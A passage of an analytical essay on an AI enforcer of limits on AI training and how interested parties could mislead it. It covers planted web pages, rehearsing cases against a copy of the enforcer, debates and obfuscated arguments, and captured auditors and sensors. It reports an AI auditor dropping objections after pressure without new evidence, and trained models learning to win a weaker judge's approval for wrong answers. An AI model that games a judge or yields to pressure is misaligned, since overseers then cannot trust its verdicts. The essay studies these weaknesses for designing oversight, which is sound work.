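An enforcer that searches the web for technical background could find pages that an interested party had published. In 2024 Wan, Wallace and Klein found that models judged web pages mostly by how relevant they were to the question, and largely ignored signs of quality such as scientific references. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) found that basic systems that look up documents before answering treated all the documents as equally valid. Giving the systems background on each publisher helped them resolve conflicts in the evidence.

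Some evidence suggests that planted material reaches chatbots' answers, but estimates of how often vary. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that in about a third of its tests, ten leading chatbots repeated false stories spread by a pro-Russian network of websites. A study published that August in Harvard's *Misinformation Review* found such stories in 5 per cent of answers. It concluded that chatbots used the network's sites mainly when they could find little else on a subject.

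If that is right, an enforcer could be more exposed to planted pages than an ordinary chatbot. Few people write about how much power a particular chip draws during training, so a handful of planted pages might be most of what exists on the subject. The enforcer could exclude the open web from its evidence, but the same pages might already be in its training data.

A model that finds reliable pages next to planted ones may not report the conflict. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found that the language a document is written in affects whether a model adopts the document's version of the facts. The paper cites evidence that leading models notice conflicting information somewhat more than half the time, and cautions that its own results may not apply to the strongest models when they reason at length.

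### An AI auditor that changed its verdict

An enforcer would probably let the operator reply before closing its facility. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes a simulation of this stage, in which one AI audited another in 150 cases about procurement, access permissions and the disclosure of a model's weaknesses. In every case, the audited AI had some evidence for its decision but not enough to satisfy the rules. The auditor gave a first verdict, and in most versions the audited AI could then respond.

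In 12 per cent of cases, the auditor first objected, then declared the decision compliant after a reply that contained no new evidence. In one example, an AI proposed approving a model that performed poorly for some small businesses. It conceded that its evidence was incomplete, but argued that the model could go ahead if the weakness was disclosed and further tests were done later. The auditor had correctly identified the missing evidence, but then treated it as a caveat.

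In the 25 cases where the audited AI could not reply, the auditor never wrongly declared a decision compliant. If the true rate had been 12 per cent, that would happen by chance about one time in 25. Asking for a second opinion is also unlikely to explain the reversals, since Wang found that a neutral request to confirm an estimate barely changed the estimates of ten of the twelve configurations. A reminder to stay independent and rely on evidence cut the rate to 4 per cent.

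The simulation is small, and the post does not name the models, so it is hard to say whether the strongest models would behave the same way. The simulation also has no human auditors for comparison. Some of the reversals may have been reasonable because, as the post acknowledges, a reply can expose a mistake in the auditor's reasoning without adding facts. But an operator that needs only a few more months could benefit greatly if the enforcer agrees to settle the question with later tests.

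### Advantages over a human official

An AI enforcer has no pension, reputation or future employer to think about. Its training may have made it tend to agree with people, but Basta and colleagues' results suggest that this tendency is much weaker in some recent models. Designers can also measure the tendency before they give the enforcer any power.

Repeatable testing may be an AI enforcer's greatest advantage over a human official, who would remember the first case when shown it again with one detail changed. Designers could submit a file once under the operator's name and once under the rival's, repeat this thousands of times, and see whether the verdict depends on the name. They could also remove nine of twelve logs and see whether the enforcer requests the missing ones. Wang recommends testing an AI auditor's resistance to pressure before it starts work and after every update, because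 the results apply only to the version tested.

However, the tests have to resemble the real work. Pradhan and Goley's models would have passed a test that showed them only the impossible retention statistic.

Small changes of wording can greatly affect how an AI weighs evidence, although it can in principle apply one standard everywhere, unlike human inspectors, who differ from each other and from day to day. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026), in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, asked models from OpenAI and Anthropic how far to trust a person who reported the colour of a chip drawn from an urn. The reports were true 80 per cent of the time, but the models were not told this. In the configuration with the widest gap, the model treated the report as worthless 46 per cent of the time when the prompt called the person Black, and 9 per cent when it called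 the person white. The models' explanations often described ignoring race in order to be impartial.

In the facility example, testimony from a witness who is right 80 per cent of the time is as strong evidence of a breach as the flat power reading, which was enough to justify closure. An enforcer that had only this testimony and ignored it would leave the facility open. If it ignored witnesses from some groups or countries more often than others, it would be applying different standards without saying that it distrusted anyone.

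Warning the models that reports could be inaccurate made them dismiss reports about twice as often. Feedback worked better. Telling the models after each of twelve rounds whether the report had been true almost eliminated the gap in trust between Black and white reporters in four of five configurations. A world enforcer would often have to wait much longer to learn whether a witness was right, but its designers could give it this kind of practice on past cases.

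### A fixed and predictable target

A party that can predict how the enforcer will respond can tailor its evidence accordingly. With a copy of the enforcer, or a similar enough model, it could privately test many versions of its case and submit the one that worked. Human officials are predictable too, but a party can't test its case on an exact copy of an official.

Suppose each new version of a weak case has a 12 per cent chance of persuading the enforcer, as in the auditing simulation. Suppose also that the outcomes are independent and that the real enforcer always reaches the same verdict as the copy.

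| Versions the operator tries | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 12% each | Chance that at least one succeeds, at 4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 10 | 72% | 34% |
| 20 | 92% | 56% |
| 50 | More than 99% | 87% |

Reducing the error rate from 12 to 4 per cent would protect the enforcer well against an operator with one attempt. But an operator that can rehearse would just need an average of about 25 attempts instead of about 8, which would take little extra effort. An error rate measured on ordinary cases could therefore make the enforcer look much safer than it is.

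Keeping the model secret would make rehearsal harder. But rival powers would want to inspect an enforcer before submitting to it, and whatever their experts learned could help them build an imitation. Random variation in the enforcer's answers would make evidence that succeeded in rehearsal less certain to succeed again, but it would also mean treating identical cases differently.

Identical copies of an AI enforcer also share their mistakes. Suppose an argument would fool one human inspector in ten. If 100 operators each used it on a different inspector, about ten would succeed, and the other inspectors could warn their colleagues. If the argument had a one in ten chance of fooling an AI enforcer, it would work at all 100 facilities or at none. The average number of errors is the same, but an operator with a copy of the AI could find out in advance whether the argument works.

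*AGI and Lock-in* suggests a majority vote among copies of the AI, but this would not correct a blind spot that all the copies share. Using models from several developers should help more. If three models each made independent errors in 10 per cent of cases, the majority would be wrong in only 2.8 per cent. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, particularly if they are accurate or come from the same developer. The majority's true error rate would therefore be between 2.8 and 10 per cent, and might move closer to 10 as models improve.

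Designers could also correct a mistake in every copy at once, which is much faster than retraining thousands of inspectors. But someone would have to notice the mistake first, and with identical copies there would be no dissenting inspector to point it out.

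## Setting interested parties against each other

Identical copies of an AI enforcer are unlikely to notice each other's mistakes, but in most disputes one of the parties would gain by pointing them out. Many courts rely on this. Each side looks for evidence the other would rather leave out, and the judge hears both. An enforcer could likewise let the operator and the rival state respond to each other's submissions.

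### When competition brings out the evidence

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) examine the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. They assume that evidence is verifiable. If the decision maker knows what the parties want and what evidence they could have, and understands their strategies, it may not need competition, because its suspicion of any silence can force even a single party to disclose everything.

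Competition helps a naive decision maker more. Suppose the enforcer treats every log as a random draw, and the operator of a facility in breach again submits only its three clean logs. This cuts the odds of a breach to 1 to 63. A rival with just four of the nine incriminating logs can raise the odds to 9 to 7, and the enforcer then shuts the facility without realising that the operator had picked its logs. At a lawful facility, the operator could answer the rival's three incriminating logs with nine clean ones. When two parties want opposite decisions, one of them always wants the right one and will show the evidence for it.

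This works only if that party has the evidence. *Do More Powerful Interest Groups Have a Disproportionate Influence on Policy?* (Sharif and Swank, 2019) points out that the result depends on both parties being fully informed, and a rival state would seldom have the operator's logs. If it had only three of the incriminating logs, submitting them would just return the naive enforcer to its prior of 0.3, and the facility would stay open. Each side also has to see the other's submissions to answer them, and some of the states that gave nuclear inspectors intelligence on Iran would not allow that.

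Milgrom and Roberts also found settings in which the decision maker needs both competition and scepticism. The secretly funded laboratory from the section on withholding illustrates this. The enforcer learned nothing from its silence, but suppose a second laboratory also knows the truth, and the enforcer knows that the operator funds at least one of the two. If the facility were lawful, the operator's laboratory would publish a clean finding. A sceptical enforcer that hears from neither laboratory can therefore conclude there is a breach, while a naive one would leave the facility open.

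Opposed parties are less helpful when they can distort the facts. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari 2022) models two informed parties who can misreport but lose more the bigger their lie is. Both tell the truth when a case is extreme enough, but in closer cases they sometimes lie, and the decision maker can't always tell who is right. An inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge investigates, may then work better than an adversarial one.

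### Advisers who cannot prove anything

Hearing both sides can help even if neither can prove anything. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed this in a 2001 article about two advisers who both know the truth and speak in turn. The decision maker gains nothing by consulting the second adviser if both are biased in the same direction, but always gains by consulting both if their biases are opposed. Letting them rebut each other may then bring out the whole truth.

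In the earlier example of cheap talk, a rival wanted each restriction to be 0.1 higher than the facility's danger, and could credibly report only whether the danger was above or below 0.3. Suppose the operator also reports, and wants each restriction to be 0.1 lower than the danger. Together they can credibly report whether the danger is below 0.2, between 0.2 and 0.8, or above 0.8, because the rival will admit when it is in the lowest range and the operator will admit when it is in the highest. This removes 77 per cent of the enforcer's uncertainty, compared with 63 per cent when only the rival reports.

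Both parties in this example have moderate aims. If the rival wanted the facility shut and the operator wanted it open, no matter how safe it was, the enforcer would learn nothing from hearing both.

### Answering one test with another

Opposition works particularly well against a party that influences the enforcer by choosing a test. The rival's best test flagged 30 facilities in breach and 30 lawful ones, which was just enough to get all 60 shut. Suppose the operators of the flagged facilities may now jointly commission a further test. Their best choice is one that confirms one breach and clears the other 59 facilities. Of those 59, 29 (49 per cent) are in breach, so the enforcer leaves them all open.

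A rival that expected this would choose a different test in the first place:

| Facilities that the rival's test flags | Closures without a further test | Closures after the operators' best further test |
|---|---|---|
| 30 in breach, 30 lawful | 60 | 1 |
| 30 in breach, 10 lawful | 40 | 21 |
| 30 in breach, none lawful | 30 | 30 |

The rival now does best with a perfect test, because no further test can cast doubt on its results. The enforcer shuts exactly the facilities in breach, and the operators never have to use their right to reply.

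If no perfect test exists, the right to reply helps much less. Suppose the best available test wrongly flags 10 lawful facilities. The operators' further test clears those 10 but also clears 9 that are in breach, so the enforcer makes 9 errors instead of 10. The rival would then need a right to test the cleared facilities again.

In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2017) found that competition can increase or decrease how much interested parties reveal. They also identified a condition under which competing parties always reveal at least as much as they would if they colluded. Roughly, each party must be able to add any amount of detail to what the others' tests show. The enforcer would lose that guarantee if only one side had the equipment for a finer test.

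Wu and Ye (2021) tested this in *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* by asking people to guess the colour of a hidden ball. A single player who wanted the guessers to give a particular answer chose a noisy test, and they followed its results, much as the theory predicts. When two players with opposed interests chose their tests publicly, one after the other, they revealed more in total.

### Hiring advocates

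An enforcer might have to pay for research that neither party wants to do. It could hire one impartial investigator or two partisan ones. *Advocates*, a 1999 article by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, argues for hiring the partisans.

Suppose the enforcer can tighten a facility's restrictions, relax them or leave them alone. Someone can search for incriminating evidence, for exonerating evidence or for both. Each search costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If both searches succeed or both fail, the enforcer leaves the restrictions alone. The enforcer cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it pays the searcher according to its own decision.

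An impartial investigator who earns a bonus whenever the restrictions change has a 50 per cent chance of earning it after one search. The chance is still 50 per cent after two searches, because a second discovery would cancel the first, so no bonus makes the second search worthwhile. But if one advocate earns a bonus for tighter restrictions and another for looser ones, each has a 25 per cent chance of earning it by searching and no chance otherwise. A bonus of 4 covers the cost of searching.

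The advantage of using opposing advocates comes from paying for decisions rather than for evidence. If the enforcer could check each piece of evidence and pay 2 for it directly, one investigator would be willing to do both searches and would have no reason to hide anything. Advocates have a reason to hide evidence that helps the other side, so the enforcer depends on each advocate being able to find what the other hides.

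### Whether the richer side wins

In Sharif and Swank's model, two opposed parties search for verifiable evidence and hide whatever hurts them, and the decision maker chooses a point on a scale. On average, this competition doesn't favour the side that can afford more research.

Suppose a facility's danger is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the enforcer sets the restriction at its best estimate of the danger. The operator has an 84 per cent chance of learning the true figure, and the poorer rival has a 36 per cent chance. The operator reveals any figure below 0.67, and the rival reveals any figure above it. If both stay silent, the enforcer sets the restriction at 0.67 instead of 0.5, because the operator is more likely to be hiding what it learned. The operator supplies evidence more often, but the higher restriction when both are silent offsets this advantage, so the average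 restriction is still 0.5.

That average hides some large mistakes. The most dangerous third of facilities have an average danger of 0.83 but an average restriction of only 0.73, because the rival often has no evidence to present.

The enforcer must also know how well each side can investigate. If it thought the operator had only a 36 per cent chance of learning the truth, it would set a restriction of 0.5 whenever both sides were silent. The operator would then hide every figure above 0.5, and the average restriction would fall to 0.44. An operator could therefore gain by making its research budget look small, for example by paying for studies through a trade association.

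The neutrality result also fails when the decision is yes-or-no. Suppose 30 of 100 facilities are in breach, each side has a 60 per cent chance of finding proof when the truth favours it, and lawful operators show their proof because it spares them inspections. The rival exposes 18 of the facilities in breach, and the enforcer shuts those and leaves the rest open. If the rival's chance rises to 90 per cent, the enforcer shuts 27. If only the operators' chance rises to 90 per cent, an operator's silence becomes such strong evidence of a breach that the enforcer shuts all 30 facilities in breach and 7 lawful ones. Resources therefore change the number of closures, although more research also reduces errors, from 12 to 3 when the rival does it and to 7 when the operators do.

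In Sharif and Swank's model, nobody would pay to search for evidence if parties had to reveal everything they found, because a finding would be as likely to hurt a party as to help it. An enforcer could still demand logs that a facility routinely produces. But if the rival had to publish every satellite image it took, including those that helped the operator, it might have less reason to look.

### When nobody speaks for the other side

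Setting interested parties against each other works only if at least one of them wants the enforcer to hear the missing evidence. American and Chinese companies might compete fiercely and still agree that the limit on training runs should be high. If the enforcer asked them whether a proposed test was too strict, both would have the same reason to say yes. Comments from more companies would not have improved the American rule on chemical storage tanks, because industry commenters already far outnumbered the public interest groups.

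The people a breach would harm may be too scattered to take part. Sharif and Swank cite the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small groups organise more easily and may therefore have disproportionate influence. Suppose a banned run is worth $500 million to its operator and imposes an expected harm of $1 on each of 8 billion people. The total harm is 16 times the gain, but no individual would spend more than a dollar to prove the harm. The enforcer could hire an advocate for these people, but it would have to choose the advocate and find the money.

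The parties could also agree not to report each other's breaches. Suppose each great power gains 10 when the enforcer shuts a facility belonging to the other, and loses 20 when it shuts one of its own. If each exposes a breach by the other, both end up 10 worse off than if both had stayed silent. Each would be tempted to break the pact, but the other could retaliate at once, so the pact might well last. Smaller states with their own satellites would make it harder to sustain.

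### How an extra source can reduce disclosure

Adding a source can harm the enforcer even if the source is honest. Suppose every operator can prove what its chips are doing, but only by exposing trade secrets. If the tightest restriction does an operator 1 unit of harm, exposing its secrets does 0.25. The enforcer sets restrictions in proportion to the probability of a breach. A lawful operator that did not disclose while others did would look guilty and get the tightest restriction. All lawful operators therefore disclose, and the enforcer learns the truth about every facility.

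Now a university laboratory starts investigating too, and discovers and publishes the truth 80 per cent of the time. A lawful operator that stays silent looks guilty only in the other 20 per cent of cases, so disclosure saves it at most 0.2. Since that is less than 0.25, lawful operators stop disclosing, and the enforcer learns the truth about only 80 per cent of facilities.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, prove a general version of this. When disclosure is costly, each party discloses less as the other sources become more informative, because it relies partly on them to correct a bad impression. Adding a source can therefore leave the decision-maker less informed overall, even if the new source is biased in the opposite direction.

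The effect reverses when hiding evidence costs money, and each source then makes the others more willing to disclose. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which American regulators fined $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury. An enforcer would therefore do well to protect trade secrets and penalise concealment before inviting more parties to give evidence.

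### Debates between AI advocates

The parties would probably use AI systems to argue their cases, and these might be more capable than the enforcer. An enforcer that restarts from a fixed copy would fall further behind each year. Researchers have studied a similar situation because people may need to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They study debates in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. They usually compare these debates with a single advocate that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

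*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate after hearing a debate than after hearing a single advocate. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that in one of these experiments, by Akbir Khan and colleagues, judges agreed more often with stronger single advocates and became less accurate as a result. But in much of this work, the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped less when nothing was hidden from the judge.

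Two later studies tested debate on subjects that people might already be wrong about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy on factual claims by 6.9 per cent, while a single advocate lowered it by 1.3 per cent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used ten little-known scientific and technological topics and had about half of the judges start with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. A single advocate made no clear difference, but debate raised people's accuracy from 41 to 58 per cent, compared with the 50 per cent they would have got by guessing.

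AI judges gave mixed results. This table shows their accuracy when the researchers had not given them a false belief to start with:

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. The best models now available are stronger than any of these judges, but the advocates they would face are stronger too.

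Carro and colleagues also tried panels of judges. Human panels reached 65 per cent accuracy when their votes were weighted by confidence. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed the case until they agreed, their accuracy fell, mostly because discussion made panels worse when two judges had started with the correct belief and one had not. On this evidence, the copies of the enforcer that *AGI and Lock-in* proposes should vote separately instead of conferring.

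Whether debate helps an AI judge seems to depend on whether the judge checks the objections. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic clearly helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from accepting wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less after hearing the critic, treating the objections as testimony.

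Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that an enforcer should treat the rival's objection as something to investigate. Elasky and colleagues also found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rebuttals added nothing measurable, so a short hearing might be enough.

Parties could also train their AI advocates against a copy of the enforcer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a weaker AI judge accepted its answer. The model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers. When they trained a critic alongside the model, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The best accuracy was only about 2 percentage points higher with the critic, but it lasted instead of declining.

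The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit stopped this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated objections. If an AI enforcer had the same weakness, a rival could exploit it to get lawful facilities shut down.

### Arguments too long for anyone to check

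A debate can also fail because neither side can find the flaw in an argument. The operator might defend its facility with a chain of 1,000 steps, one of which is false, without knowing which one. The rival knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to guess which step to challenge, so it has a one in a thousand chance of showing the enforcer the false one. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) explains that a dishonest debater can use one to force a draw, and an operator whose facility stays open by default needs only a draw.

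*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes changing the opponent's task. The operator would still break its claim into smaller ones, but the opponent would only have to estimate how likely each is to be true. The operator would then have to show that one of the estimates was wrong. If neither side can find the flaw in the operator's argument, the operator can't do this and loses. An honest operator can still win, provided that its argument still holds when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly.

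*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger result with a simpler method, in which the rival either picks a smaller claim to examine or objects that the argument is too fragile. Suppose everyone accepts that the facility is lawful if most of its 99 activity records show ordinary use, and the operator claims that 66 of them do. If the facility is in breach, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of the 66 claims must be false. A rival that checks one claim at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false one, and ten checks would find one about 96 per cent of the time. But if the operator claims only 50 records, a single false claim could change the verdict, and ten checks might find it only a fifth of the time. The rival would then object that the argument is too fragile, and the operator would lose.

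An enforcer could insist on arguments whose conclusions would hold even if a few of their claims were false. Anyone who wanted to mislead it would then have to tell many lies, and checking a small sample of the claims would expose them. This partly addresses the problem of the operator that buries five false claims among thousands of true ones.

Longer arguments still require more checking. If each record rests on 99 others, and each of those on 99 more, a single path through all three layers has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false claim. The rival would have to follow about 190 paths to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. That is far fewer than the 970,299 claims in the bottom layer, but the enforcer has to judge the claim at the end of each path directly, perhaps by sending an inspector. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better without further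 assumptions about how those final judgments work.

Some honest operators would lose under these rules. If a lawful facility's only defence were a long chain in which every step mattered, the enforcer would have to reject that defence because it could not tell the chain from one with a hidden flaw. Operators would therefore have a strong reason to keep several independent records of the same activity before anyone accused them.

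## Evidence the enforcer gathers for itself

An operator still controls the records it keeps for its own defence. An enforcer could rely on them less by sending its own inspectors and installing its own sensors. The best evidence on whether this works comes from pollution control, where governments in India, China and the United States have tried several ways of measuring pollution that factories and cities would rather hide.

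### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably making up readings.

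The researchers and the state's pollution regulator tried a different system at about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

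Near the end, the engineers also took readings at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the engineers found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed about 29 readings in every 100. The new system cut this to about 5. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better firms.

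The plants responded by cutting their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. This pattern probably arose because a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the excess was less than half the limit.

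An AI enforcer could hire laboratories in the same way, drawing them at random and paying them from a common fund. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which mattered most, although reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. The plants were small or medium-sized, with less than about $2 million of capital each, and the operator of a large data centre could offer an auditor far more than they could.

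### Replacing local reports with automatic monitors

China's central government used to learn about air pollution from city officials, whose promotion depended partly on the figures. Local bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside checks, so they could drop the worst hours or report a lower number. Between 2012 and 2014, the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sends it readings in real time and raises an alert when readings from neighbouring stations are inconsistent.

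*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after automation. Recorded levels of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across, immediately rose by 35 micrograms per cubic metre. This was 35 per cent of the average level recorded after automation, so the old figures had left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite data showed no jump at the same time, and the instruments that measured PM10 had not changed.

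Some of the rise may have an innocent cause, because the new system also raised the minimum hours of readings per day from 12 to 20. But the gap varied greatly between cities and was largest in poorer and more polluted ones. The researchers found clear under-reporting in 33 of the 74 cities they could study separately.

For the suspected computing facility, the equivalent would be a power meter that sends readings directly to the enforcer every minute, replacing the operator's monthly summary. The operator could still alter what the meter measures but could no longer choose which hours of data to submit.

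### Why inspections should be unpredictable

An enforcer with too few inspectors or sensors can watch only part of the time. Many American air monitors measured particles on only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the dates in advance. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to check the air on the other five days. The air around these monitors was 1.6 per cent cleaner on monitored days, and more than 7 per cent cleaner where a county had recently come close to the legal limit. There was no such gap around monitors that ran every day, and the gap disappeared when a one-day-in-six monitor closed.

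An operator with a banned training run could do much the same. If it knows the dates of inspections, it can pause the run and hide the evidence before each one, however many there are. Suppose instead that inspectors arrive at random, with the same probability *p* every day, and that any visit during the run exposes and stops it. If the run takes 100 days, the chance of catching it is

D = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰⁰

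As with the penalty for false claims, a loss deters the operator only if it is more than (1 − D) / D times what the operator would gain by finishing the run.

| Average number of random visits a year | Chance of catching a 100-day run | Loss needed to deter it, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 67% | 0.5 |
| 12 | 96% | 0.04 |

If the run would give the operator's country a decisive lead, the gain might be ten times as large as any loss the enforcer could impose. Deterring the operator would then require a detection chance of about 91 per cent, which would take roughly nine visits a year, or about 17 if each visit had only an even chance of exposing the run. The chance of a visit also has to be the same every day. If the enforcer never returned within a month of a visit, the operator would have a safe month after each one.

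But random visits are a poor way to find the worst offenders. In a second experiment in Gujarat, the regulator doubled inspections at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly, because the extra visits turned up fewer extreme violators than those the regulator chose. They estimate that targeted inspections reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

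An enforcer should therefore probably send most of its inspectors where it has reason to suspect a breach. But some of those suspicions will be based on tips from interested parties, who can steer inspectors towards their enemies. A smaller number of random visits would expose this. If nine tenths of the tips concerned Chinese facilities, but random visits found breaches just as often at American ones, the enforcer would know that its informants were one-sided. Random visits provide the unskewed sample that the test for capture requires. The enforcer could also use them to learn how many lawful facilities have a flat power draw or keep no logs. Otherwise it would have to take those figures from somebody else's study.

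### What an enforcer could see of AI training

Scher and colleagues argue that limits on AI training are practical to verify because the most advanced models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. Under their draft treaty, states would track new chips from production, find existing ones, and monitor how their owners use them.

Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of the chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's account of the run. If 10,000 of a country's 100,000 monitored chips took part in a banned run, a random sample of 29 chips would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

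A small run is much harder to find. Nvidia's H100, a chip announced in 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, 300 of them would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, and fewer would be needed with newer chips. Inspectors would have to check about 1,000 of the 100,000 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of sampling at least one of those 300. A cautious limit is therefore harder to enforce than one that only the largest runs would exceed.

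Even with excellent monitoring, the enforcer would need outsiders for several kinds of evidence:

| What the enforcer wants to know | What it could observe itself | What would still come from others |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Factory output, shipments, chips at declared sites | Leads to undeclared sites |
| What the chips are doing | Power draw, signals and snapshots from monitored chips | The developer's account of the run |
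| Whether research is making training cheaper | Very little | Interviews and whistleblowers |
| How dangerous a model would be | Its own tests of a finished model | Forecasts about models that nobody has trained |
| Why an operator is stockpiling chips | The size of the stockpile | Statements by the operator, or spies' reports about its plans |

Secret sites are the most serious gap. Random inspections draw from a list of known facilities, so they will never reach a site that isn't on it. Three hundred H100s with their cooling might use 400 kilowatts, about as much as a large supermarket, and a satellite would have trouble picking out such a building. The enforcer would have to track chips before they disappeared and rely on tips from employees and states' intelligence agencies. Those tips would have all the problems of accusations that it cannot check.

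Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, so they set a low limit. An enforcer could count operations perfectly and still depend on outside experts' forecasts of danger to tell whether the limit was right. Testing finished models would help, but only after the training run that the rule was supposed to prevent.

### Who builds, places and maintains the sensors

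Manipulation of China's pollution data continued after monitoring was automated. Local workers sprayed water near monitoring stations to lower the readings, and officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton or gauze into the sampling equipment. Spraying water is informational capture because the instruments correctly measured unusually clean air, while stuffing the equipment is closer to tampering.

In 2016 the central government took the stations away from the cities and hired six private firms to run them. Its precautions were much like those in Gujarat. It chose and paid the firms itself, gave neighbouring cities different operators, and in practice kept the firms out of their home cities. But it did not stop cities from hiring the firms for other work.

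Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities soon gave more business to the firms that ran their pollution monitors. Among cities and firms that did business with each other at some point between 2015 and 2018, the chance that a given pair signed a contract in a given quarter was 12.5 per cent before the reform. Afterwards, it rose by about 17 percentage points more if the firm ran the city's monitors than if it did not. The increase came from cities whose leaders were still young enough for promotion. After a city signed such a contract, its recorded pollution fell, but pollution measured by satellite did not. The city also punished fewer polluters near its monitors. By a rough estimate, collusion in these cities undid between 65 and 130 per cent of any improvement from the reform.

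This does not prove that any particular firm falsified its data, because cities chose when to sign the contracts, and those that signed were already more polluted. But an innocent explanation would have to account for both the difference between the ground and satellite readings and the link to promotion. The central government paid the monitors properly for their work, but the cities appear to have paid them as well, through the contracts.

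The obvious remedy is to ban monitoring firms from doing any other business with the parties they monitor, but Fisman and colleagues suggest that such a ban might have discouraged firms from bidding. The problem could be worse for AI chips, because few companies could build a secure monitoring device for an advanced chip, and the data centres it monitored would probably be among their largest customers.

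Whoever operates a sensor can choose when to switch it off. American states run the monitors that determine whether they meet federal air standards, and each monitor is typically allowed to miss up to a quarter of its required readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether more than 1,300 monitors recorded less on days when local governments had forecast bad air. It found groups of suspicious monitors in at least 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City collected a third less data on such days. Federal officials suggested that local agencies might have been servicing the monitors to prepare for the pollution, but Mu and colleagues think this does not fit the data, because the monitors missed the pollution peaks.

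Where monitors are placed also affects the evidence an enforcer gathers. *Discrimination in Ambient Air Pollution Monitoring?* (Grainger and Schreiber 2019) cites earlier evidence that local regulators in the United States avoid pollution hotspots when placing monitors. *Satellites Can Supplement the Clean Air Act's Land-Based Air Monitoring Network*, published in *Resources*, cautions that statistics can show that monitors miss hotspots but cannot reveal anyone's motive. At a computing facility, a technician could put an accurate meter on the connection to the public grid and leave the operator's own gas turbines unmetered.

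Even a well-placed sensor becomes less informative once people know where it is. According to HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025), Chinese cities responded to monitoring in ways that made the monitors less representative of the city's air as a whole. If a city cleans the air around its stations more than elsewhere, the average of their accurate readings will make the city's air seem cleaner than it is.

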